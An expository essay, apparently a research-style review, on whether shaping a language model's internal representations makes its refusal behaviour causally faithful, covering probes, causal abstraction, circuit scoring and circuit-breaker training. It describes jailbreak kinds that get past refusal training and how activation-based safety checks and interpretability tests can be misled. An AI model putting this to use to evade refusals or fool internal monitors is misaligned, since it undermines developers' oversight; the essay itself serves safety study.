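# Does shaping a model's internal representations make its safety behaviour mechanistically faithful, or only correlated with its outputs?

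## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to make a nerve agent. This training usually scores only the text the model writes. Some methods, called representation shaping, also score the numbers the network computes while producing that text, and push them towards one region in safe cases and another in unsafe ones. The question is whether the model uses the resulting structure when it refuses or complies, or whether the structure only accompanies the behaviour.

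Suppose a user asks a model for a threatening letter to a neighbour, and the model declines. A researcher records the numbers the model computes internally for this request and a few hundred others, then reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the points vary most. On the resulting plot, the harmful and harmless requests form two clearly separated clusters. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes plots of this kind for the reasoning of two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Someone looks at the plot and concludes that the model refused because the request fell in the harmful cluster.

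That conclusion depends on four conditions that no plot can show. Later parts of the network must use whatever separates the clouds. Moving a harmful request's point into the harmless cloud, with the prompt unchanged, must turn the refusal into compliance. Refusal must not depend mainly on some other path. These conditions must also hold for requests that nobody plotted, including those worded to evade the training. The plot would look the same if the clouds tracked violent vocabulary and something else in the network, also sensitive to that vocabulary, produced the refusal. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about model internals, gives the general form of this worry: an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

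### Layers, activations and refusal training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both updates to the vector it received. For token $t$ at layer $l$,

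$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{l}.$$

The vector $h_t^{l}$ is the activation, or hidden state, at layer $l$ and token $t$. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. Each component reads the stream through its own linear projection. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so a single head misses most of the stream's contents. The stream can therefore contain a fact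 about the request that an outside observer can easily find but no later component reads.

After its first training, a model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it in several stages to carry out harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, typically with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They train it on example answers or reward the answers that people prefer. The loss, the number that training reduces, is usually calculated from the output text alone, with no term for any internal variable.

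Refusal training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use three kinds: a string of optimised tokens added to the request, a persuasive rewording, and a ready-made template wrapped around it. The opposite fault is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Both failures are useful to researchers because whether the model refuses no longer matches whether the request is harmful. On ordinary prompts the two nearly always match, so a pattern in the activations could correspond to either.

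### Directions and probes

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The commonest way to get one is to average the activations over a set of harmful prompts, average them over a set of harmless prompts, subtract, and rescale:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

This is the difference-in-means formula, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The projection $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Each layer and token position yields its own $\hat r$, so Arditi and colleagues test these candidates and pick the one that works best at removing and inducing refusal. They call it the refusal direction. However, the two groups in the formula differ in whether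 the *request* is harmful, so the subtraction alone doesn't establish whether the result tracks harm, refusal or a mixture.

A linear probe gets at the same information by fitting a classifier:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations with known labels, fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and checks the accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. The language model stays untouched throughout. A good score means that a simple rule can recover the label from the activations. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, puts its value in about those terms: *Probing Classifiers* (2021) finds absolute claims about the quality of a representation hard to make, and defends relative ones about how easily a property can be extracted.

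### Four claims

Research papers often claim much more than a probe shows. Joshi and colleagues used the causal ladder, a scale that sorts claims by the evidence they need, to annotate 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals. About half could be read as claiming more than the method behind them supports. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which, as Joshi and colleagues point out, may only be the field's usual wording.

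A made-up model with two internal numbers helps to distinguish the claims. Its activation is $(u, v)$, and it refuses exactly when $u$ is positive. In the researcher's data, every harmful request gives $(1, 1)$ and every harmless one gives $(-1, -1)$.

The weakest claim is that the label can be decoded from the activations. Here that is true of both $u$ and $v$. A probe that reads only $v$ classifies every request correctly, even though $v$ has no effect on anything.

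The claim that the decoded variable affects the output is stronger, and testing it takes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. On a harmful request, the model still refuses when $v$ is set to $-1$ but complies when $u$ is set to $-1$. The difference-in-means direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, mixes the two equally. Pushing an activation far enough along it flips the answer, so the direction controls refusal even though its $v$ component has no effect. Joshi and colleagues warn that, in general, a steering vector that controls behaviour may entangle several concepts and may work through something other than the model's natural computation.

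A stronger claim is that the variable is the main route to the output. Suppose the model has a third number $w$ and refuses when either $u$ or $w$ is positive. Raising $u$ still produces a refusal, but if most harmful requests also make $w$ positive, erasing $u$ changes very little. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about refusal in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals for safety. A direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only structure that does so, or the model's whole representation of refusal.

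The final claim is that the account holds on new inputs. In the model with two numbers, suppose a jailbreak produces $(-1, 1)$. The probe on $v$ classifies the request as harmful, but the model complies. Explaining refusal by $v$ therefore fails on this input, even though it fit every case in the original data.

### What makes an account faithful

An account of a model is mechanistically faithful when the internal variables it names are the ones the model uses, so that changing them changes behaviour as the account predicts, including on new inputs. Being able to decode a variable from the model's activations does not by itself show that the model uses it. Strictly, faithfulness is a property of an account, not of a behaviour. Asking whether representation shaping makes safety behaviour mechanistically faithful is therefore shorthand for asking whether the trained model refuses because its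 activations lie in the unsafe region, as the training suggests.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, raises the concern that a simplified stand-in for part of a network may give the right outputs by a different mechanism, just as many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. The stand-in may then behave differently on unfamiliar data. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal mechanisms. The paper's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate values given by the explanation to closely match the model's activations at each layer, over some distribution of data.

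That definition is looser than the idea behind it. An account of the two-number model could compute $u$ and $v$ correctly, give the rule as "refuse when $v$ is positive", and match every activation and output in the researcher's data, even though $v$ is the wrong variable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing two ways to measure the mismatch between account and model. Measuring it on natural data captures only observational agreement, while measuring it on data from interventions captures causal faithfulness. The paper also treats faithfulness as approximate and relative to the test data, which seems right for anything as large as a language model, since an account can be mostly true, or true for one family of prompts.

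*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how persuasive an interpretation is to people. Two well-separated clouds on a plot, for example, are highly plausible, but that does not establish that the interpretation is faithful.

### A cause during training and a mediator at run time

Suppose a developer adds a shaping term to the loss, and the resulting model refuses more jailbreaks. To test whether the term caused the improvement, one trains the model twice from the same starting point on the same data, once with the term and once without it, and compares the behaviour. A mediator is an internal variable through which an input's effect on the output passes when the model runs. To test whether the new structure mediates refusal, one freezes the weights of the model trained with the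 term, changes its activations, and checks whether the refusals change.

Shaping a representation during training can make a model refuse more often even if the model doesn't use that representation to refuse at run time. This can happen because training adjusts weights, and the same weights affect many activations. Suppose the shaping term rewards distance between the clouds, and training satisfies it by stretching $v$ from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 5$. Suppose the same weight changes also happen to make $u$ positive on more jailbreaks. The shaping term has then caused the model to refuse more often, but $v$ still has no effect on refusal, so removing the separation in $v$ would leave every refusal in place.

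The plot is now more misleading. A jailbreak that still succeeds might produce the activation $(-1, 5)$, which scores about 4.7 along the new difference-in-means direction, compared with about 5.1 for the centre of the harmful cloud. The activation lies close to those of the refused requests, but the model complies.

Finding that a variable mediates refusal also doesn't show that the shaping term had any effect, because ordinary refusal training may have already produced that variable. Whether a variable mediates refusal and whether shaping produced it are therefore separate questions. Both arise for CRAFT, a method from Luo and colleagues that rewards a model partly for where its hidden states lie.

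### Written reasoning is a different object

Researchers also apply the word "faithful" to the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The model itself produces this explanation, and researchers worry that the written steps may not be the ones that led to the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that counts such a self-explanation as faithful if reading it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

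This test does not examine the model's activations, so written reasoning could pass it without showing which activations produce the refusal. Conversely, an account of the activations could identify the right direction even if the model's written reasoning never mentions harm. The two senses of faithfulness are easy to confuse when training scores both the written reasoning and the activations. Even if the two scores agree, the model's answer may not depend on the written reasoning or on the activations that were scored.

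### Judging a model safe from its activations

How much mechanistic faithfulness matters depends on the application. Latent Guard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, uses a model's activations to flag harmful requests sent to that model. The harmfulness label must be decodable from those activations, including on the requests that users really send. The detector doesn't need the model's own refusals to depend on the same variable, and it is most useful when the model fails to refuse.

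A developer who inspects the geometry of a newly trained model and declares that it will refuse harmful requests is predicting its behaviour on prompts nobody has tried. That prediction is only as good as the link between the geometry and the output. If the link is only a correlation in the test data, a jailbreak or later fine-tuning can break it without changing the readout. Barez and colleagues accordingly count safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the cases where mechanistic evidence is most needed, along with intentions hidden from the output and proof that a capability is absent.

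They acknowledge that the work takes substantial computing and researchers' time, and that identifying and causally confirming a mechanism does not automatically let researchers control the behaviour. In the toy model, a developer who has proved that $u$ drives refusal still has to find out about $w$.

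## What counts as evidence that an internal variable causes behaviour

The claim that a model refuses because its activations lie in a certain region is causal, and tests of such claims vary considerably in strength. Joshi and colleagues rank these tests using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

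### The causal ladder applied to refusal

Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, and let $y$ be 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it complies. To test for association, researchers record $h$ and $y$ over many prompts and check whether $h$ helps to predict $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from this layer, but this does not yet show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

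At the level of intervention, researchers replace $h$ with a chosen value, $\tilde h$, and let the remaining layers run. They then compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary rate of refusal. In Pearl's notation, $do$ means that the researchers set the value of $h$ instead of letting the model compute it. Arditi and colleagues' experiments, which add or remove the refusal direction, are interventions of this kind. A change in the refusal rate shows that intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that the layer holds *the* mechanism of refusal or that the same edit would work on a new kind of jailbreak.

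A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak produced the activations $h_0$ and the model complied, we can ask which change to $h_0$ would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, an explicit account of which variables depend on which.

A researcher can rerun a prompt through a neural network with the same weights and one internal value changed, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) stress in *Causal Abstraction* that, unlike in weather, brains or economies, every small variable in a network can be measured and changed exactly. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims about models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

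The two positions are compatible because they concern different variables. Rerunning the model with coordinate 512 set to zero shows what it would have done in that case. But safety claims are nearly always about concepts such as harm. A rerun doesn't show what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmless, because that description doesn't specify which activations should change and which should stay the same.

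### What the evidence can pin down

Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "estimand" from causal inference. It means the quantity that would answer a question if one could calculate it exactly. A probe's estimand is how well activations predict a label. Finding out whether changing the activations would stop refusals requires a different estimand, the resulting change in the refusal rate, which can't be estimated from any amount of probing data.

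Even the right estimand may leave several answers open. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the available measurements and interventions. An estimand is identifiable when it takes one value throughout each class and different values in different classes, so estimating it reveals which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, so telling them apart requires a magnet.

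The toy model from the previous section, with its two numbers renamed $a$ and $b$, illustrates this for refusal. Both numbers equal $+1$ on every harmful prompt and $-1$ on every harmless one, and the model refuses when $a > 0$. A probe on $b$ classifies every prompt correctly, but swapping $b$ between prompts changes no output. This remains true after a shaping term moves the values of $b$ to $\pm 3$, which triples the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

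A researcher who sees only prompts and outputs cannot know that the rule is $a > 0$. With $b$ again equal to $\pm 1$, the table compares four candidate rules, first on untouched prompts and then after interventions that make $a$ and $b$ disagree.

| The model refuses when | Harmful prompt, $(1, 1)$ | Harmless prompt, $(-1, -1)$ | Activations set to $(1, -1)$ | Activations set to $(-1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
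| $a > 0$ | refuses | complies | refuses | complies |
| $b > 0$ | refuses | complies | complies | refuses |
| $a + b > -1$ | refuses | complies | refuses | refuses |
| $a + b > 1$ | refuses | complies | complies | complies |

All four rules give the same outputs on unmodified prompts, so they belong to one equivalence class, and more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them. Two interventions do distinguish them, but still don't identify a unique rule. The rule $a + 0.1b > 0$ matches $a > 0$ in every column, and the two would give different outputs only if $b$ went beyond $\pm 10$.

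### Sufficient and necessary causes

Real networks often have more than one route to an output, as in the rule $a + b > -1$. On a harmless prompt, setting either variable to $+1$ brings the sum to 0 and produces a refusal, so either variable is sufficient. On a harmful prompt, setting one of them to $-1$ also brings the sum to 0, and the model still refuses, so neither variable is necessary. Researchers who only set variables to $-1$ on harmful prompts, one at a time, would find no effect for either and might conclude that refusal doesn't depend on them.

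Joshi and colleagues describe the opposite error as common. Researchers show in a patching experiment that changing a component shifts the output, then call that component "the mechanism". The experiment shows that the component is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour needs it or whether anything else would do as well. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's recommendation to patch in both directions. For refusal, that means copying activations from a harmful run into a harmless one to see whether refusal appears, and from a harmless run into a harmful one to see whether it disappears. In the toy model with two routes, copying $a$ alone passes the first test but fails the second.

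Under this rule, when the shaping term widens $b$ to $\pm 3$, $b$ becomes the only variable that determines refusal, instead of one of two. The sum is at least 2 when $b = 3$ and at most $-2$ when $b = -3$, whatever the value of $a$, so the model refuses exactly when $b$ is positive. Yet the activations are the same as in the shaped model that reads only $a$: $(1, 3)$ on harmful prompts and $(-1, -3)$ on harmless ones. A developer therefore could not tell from any measurement of the latent geometry on these prompts whether training had produced a model in which the shaped variable controls refusal or one in which it has no effect.

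### Causal abstraction

Intervening on one variable at a time becomes unwieldy in a model with thousands of them. With causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, researchers can test a whole account at once by comparing two causal models. The low-level model is the network, and the high-level model is a short algorithm with variables that people can understand. For example, the algorithm might decide whether a request is harmful, store the answer as $H$, and refuse if $H$ is true.

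An alignment connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that translates the group's values into values of that high-level variable. Any remaining low-level variables are left unassigned. In the toy model, one alignment assigns $a$ to $H$, translates positive values as "true", and leaves $b$ unassigned. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment if intervening to set $a$ in the network has the same effect, after translation, as setting $H$ in the algorithm.

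The usual way to check this is the interchange intervention, or activation patching. Researchers run the network on a source prompt and record the activations aligned with $H$. They then run it on a base prompt, overwrite those activations with the recorded values, and let the network finish. They also run the algorithm on the base prompt with the source's value of $H$. If the base prompt asks for a harmless recipe and the source prompt asks for a bomb, the algorithm refuses, and the network should refuse the recipe request too.

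Concepts seldom sit in individual coordinates of the activation vector, so researchers often insert an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that re-expresses the whole vector in new coordinates. They apply $\phi$, swap only the coordinates assigned to $H$, and apply the inverse of $\phi$ before the network continues. In a method called distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation that gradient descent adjusts until the network's outputs after a swap agree with the algorithm's. The network's weights stay frozen. (Interchange intervention training, by contrast, changes the weights so that the network comes to match the algorithm.)

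The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, M_\phi(x_i^{\text{base}}, x_i^{\text{source}}) = A(x_i^{\text{base}}, x_i^{\text{source}}) \,\big].$$

Here $M_\phi$ is the network's most likely output on the base prompt after the swap, $A$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The pairs should be held out from the search for $\phi$. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), 100% accuracy means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and lower accuracy means that it does so approximately, to that degree.

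The figure needs a baseline. In the toy model that refuses when $a > 0$, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts as bases and as sources, aligning $H$ with $a$ scores 100%. Aligning $H$ with $b$, which has no effect on the output, scores 50%, because the unchanged output is right whenever base and source carry the same label. If nine pairs in ten carried the same label, aligning $H$ with $b$ would score 90%. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction makes this dependence on the mix of pairs explicit, since it requires the researcher to choose a probability distribution over interventions as well as a measure of similarity.

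Under the rule $a + b > -1$, aligning $H$ with $a$ alone scores 75%. The only failures are harmful bases with harmless sources, where $b$ still causes refusal. Aligning $H$ with $a$ and $b$ together scores 100%, as does a longer algorithm with two variables that refuses when either is true. The one-variable account scores 100% because $a$ and $b$ always change together in the swaps. It doesn't cover prompts on which they disagree, and a successful jailbreak may well be one.

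### Scoring a circuit

Other researchers start from the network's parts. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use the simplest score, circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's:

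$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\,C(x) = M(x)\,\big],$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the model and $X$ the set of inputs. A circuit with a low error is faithful in the narrow sense that it reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed.

Circuit researchers commonly add two further criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and check that performance falls similarly in both. A circuit is minimal if every component is needed, meaning that removing any one of them clearly changes performance, at least after some of the others have been removed.

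Both criteria matter when more than one variable can produce a behaviour. Under the rule $a + b > -1$, where removing a variable means setting it to $-1$, its value on harmless prompts, a circuit containing only $a$ reproduces every output and is therefore faithful. If we remove $a$ from both the circuit and the model, the model still refuses harmful prompts through $b$, but the circuit complies with every prompt, so it was incomplete. A circuit with both variables is complete. It is also minimal, because removing $b$ changes the output once $a$ is gone. Under the rule $a > 0$, removing $b$ never changes the output, so the minimality test excludes it.

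A network has no natural off switch for a component, so "removing" one always means putting some other value in its place. The score depends on which value. Take the circuit with only $a$ again, still under the rule $a + b > -1$ and with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts:

| Value given to $b$ | Agreement with the full model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| $-1$, as on harmless prompts | 100% |
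| the value from a randomly drawn prompt | 75% |
| $+1$, as on harmful prompts | 50% |

With $b$ fixed at $+1$, the sum never falls below 0, so the model refuses every prompt and is wrong on all the harmless ones. None of the four choices is simply correct. Setting $b$ to zero is common, but $b$ never equals zero on a real prompt, so the later parts of the model receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. A faithfulness score for a safety circuit therefore means little unless the report also states which ablation was used.

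### Several incompatible accounts can pass

The toy model has so few variables that one can list every rule worth considering. Méloux and colleagues did something close to this with real but tiny networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 with zero error. Next they looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

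Starting from the algorithm did not help. They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so two incompatible accounts of what the network computes passed the same causal test.

When the exercise was repeated with hidden layers of two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

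Circuit error tests faithfulness but not completeness or minimality, so some of the 85 circuits may contain unnecessary parts. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments this did not single out one explanation either. It is less certain whether the result carries over to language models. A bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, which is some evidence that it does. But the number of interpretations fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, up to four, and language models learn a great many tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with size must show that it does. That is reasonable, but nobody can run their enumeration on a model with billions of parameters.

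### When the alignment map does the work

The alignment map $\phi$ raises a separate difficulty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, as strings of text are, that no layer loses information about the input, that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output, and that the network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.

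The proof relies on the fact that if the activations still contain the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it and put the result in its own coordinate. When a swap changes that coordinate, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm prescribes. The match is then perfect even if the network never carried out the algorithm, because the map did.

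Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm's single internal variable recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With a flexible non-linear map, however, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% at every size on untrained networks with random weights. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it, although they had by then learned at least some English. The perfect scores on untrained networks are strong evidence that the test, in this form, measures the map rather than the network.

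One obvious response is to allow only linear maps. With these, accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and it rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. A sound test should produce both results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. On that evidence, allowing only linear maps would exclude little of value, but most searches have used linear tools, which are poorly suited to finding non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy but admit that they cannot justify it formally. They advise restricting the map only where there is reason to think that the variable has a linear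 representation.

### Even linear maps can mislead

A linear map can still combine information that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammar rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They looked for this rule in Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. This gave them a variable, and when they copied its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, plural verbs became more likely.

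The model contains no such rule, but it has one direction that separates the sentences by gender and another that shifts verbs between singular and plural. The map fused the two into a single coordinate, so a difference in gender between base and source pushed the activation along the verb direction. *Parasite Features* calls the result a parasite feature. The gender direction resembles $b$ in the toy model that refuses when $a > 0$, because it is readable but the output does not depend on it.

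The second case is more plausible than the invented grammar rule. Researchers had proposed that models add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map found a two-dimensional variable that behaved as a carry should under interchange interventions. These two dimensions could control the answer, but the model hardly relied on them. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed them, it still answered 98.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 99.1% before the removal and 99.1% when two random dimensions were removed instead.

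*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can build a feature that falsely appears to cause a behaviour whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. This condition is easier to meet when the inputs form two tight, widely separated clusters, which many shaping objectives reward. If a developer shapes an unused direction into two such clusters, a later search can more easily produce false evidence that the direction causes refusal.

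### Tests on new inputs, and other checks

An alignment map that has only memorised its training data should fail on data of a different kind. In the names experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, maps did well on held-out sentences that reused the training names, but accuracy was low when a map was tested on a different set of names. The held-out prompts therefore need to differ from the training prompts in whatever the map could have memorised. For refusal, researchers might fit the map on plain harmful requests and test it on jailbreaks, or on a category of harm missing from the training set.

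Testing on new inputs can miss parasite features, which kept their effect on held-out test sentences because the directions they combine exist in the model whatever the sentence. Sutter, Yao and colleagues exposed them by moving activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recording the output at each point. For a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produces its usual output. For the parasites, the line that separated the groups of prompts was perpendicular to the line along which the output changed.

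Their removal test is also useful but not conclusive alone. They note that networks can compensate for missing components, and under the rule $a + b > -1$, removing one variable from a harmful prompt changes nothing even though the model uses it. A convincing case needs swaps that change the output, removals that fit the proposed account after allowing for possible backups, and a check that the groups of prompts lie where the account puts them before any intervention.

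Another response to non-uniqueness is to avoid choosing between interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. A similar test could compare copies of one model trained with and without a shaping term. It could indicate whether the term changed the mechanism, but not what the mechanism is.

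### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers doubt that this precision is necessary. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that accepts several incompatible explanations as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. One side in a dispute over misleading patching results defended its method on similar grounds. Joshi and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues (2025) would judge interpretability work by measurable success on well-chosen proxy tasks, because internal measures, such as how well a method reconstructs the activations, have proved poor guides.

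Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This is again a question of identifiability. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a small number of active features. The probes worked on their training distribution but failed when the data changed. The training data had not determined which features would carry over.

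The disagreement narrows once the use is specified. Joshi and colleagues themselves hold that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Classifying prompts into two groups requires only that a linear boundary survive. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual variables within it. For a filter on prompts like those already seen, $a$ and $b$ in the toy model are interchangeable, so the pragmatic view is correct. That view is much weaker as a defence of predictions about untried jailbreaks, because these may make $a$ and $b$ disagree, and the model's behaviour then depends on which of the two it uses.

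## What different training objectives constrain

A model can achieve a low loss on some training objectives without learning the mechanism its developers intended. For example, if a loss rewards distance between harmful and harmless activations, training can lower it by widening the gap between them in $b$, the unused variable in the toy model. Other objectives constrain the mechanism more tightly.

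Representation rerouting constrains where activations lie. Latent adversarial training constrains what the model writes when its activations are deliberately perturbed. Interchange intervention training constrains how the output changes when activations from one input replace those from another. Gradient routing constrains which weights learn from which data, without changing the loss.

### Position: representation rerouting

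Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline, so the model can still write the harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed changing the activations the model computes while writing such an answer, so that the defence would not depend on which prompt led to it. They call this training method representation rerouting and say the resulting model has circuit breakers.

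The method compares a frozen copy of the original model with a second copy in training. Let $h_{\text{orig}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be their activations at the same layer for the same text. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2 .$$

The rerouting term, $\mathcal{L}_s$, uses harmful text $x_s$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. The term therefore pushes the new activation away from the old one only until the two are perpendicular. The retain term, $\mathcal{L}_r$, uses text $x_r$ on which the model should not change, and penalises any change in the activation. Training minimises $c_s \mathcal{L}_s + c_r \mathcal{L}_r$. Over the run, $c_s$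 falls from a constant $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while $c_r$ rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$.

A model that refuses well seldom enters the state that the method is meant to change, so Zou and colleagues deleted the harmful requests from training examples in the harmful set and kept the harmful answers. The retain set consisted of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama-3-8B, they added examples of refusals to protect its existing refusal training.

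Neither term includes a target for the model's output. Suppose that the activation in the middle of a harmful answer is $(1, 1)$ and that only the first number affects the next word. Training can move the activation to $(1, -1)$. The cosine between the old and new activations is then 0, so the rerouting loss is zero, and the retain loss is also zero if the activations on harmless text stay at $(-1, -1)$. The model still writes the same harmful answer. In Llama-3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, and the rerouting term imposes a single inequality on them at each token and chosen layer.

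The loss permits this outcome, but training may not produce it. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B, then gave the model the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without rerouting. The cosine similarity between the two changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, but not at layer 5, before the model had generated any text of its own. The activations' norms also often became much larger, although the loss doesn't reward this.

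Zou and colleagues correctly conclude that the method has the intended effect on the representations, but the cosines mainly confirm that training achieved what the loss measures. The change in length is more informative about the output, because Llama models rescale each activation before passing it to a component. A large added vector therefore shrinks everything else the component receives, so rerouting plausibly disrupts the harmful answer itself. A direct test would be to put the original activations back into the rerouted model and check whether the harmful answer returns.

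The scores from 2024 were impressive. Across ten test conditions, including one with no attack, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. However, a drop in harmful answers doesn't require a change in the model's own mechanism. Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model as it was and halting any answer that a probe flagged as harmful. In a comparison over five conditions, a small neural-network probe brought the Llama model's average from 32.6% to 6.8%, against 3.1% for rerouting. (The attackers in this comparison did not know about the probe.)

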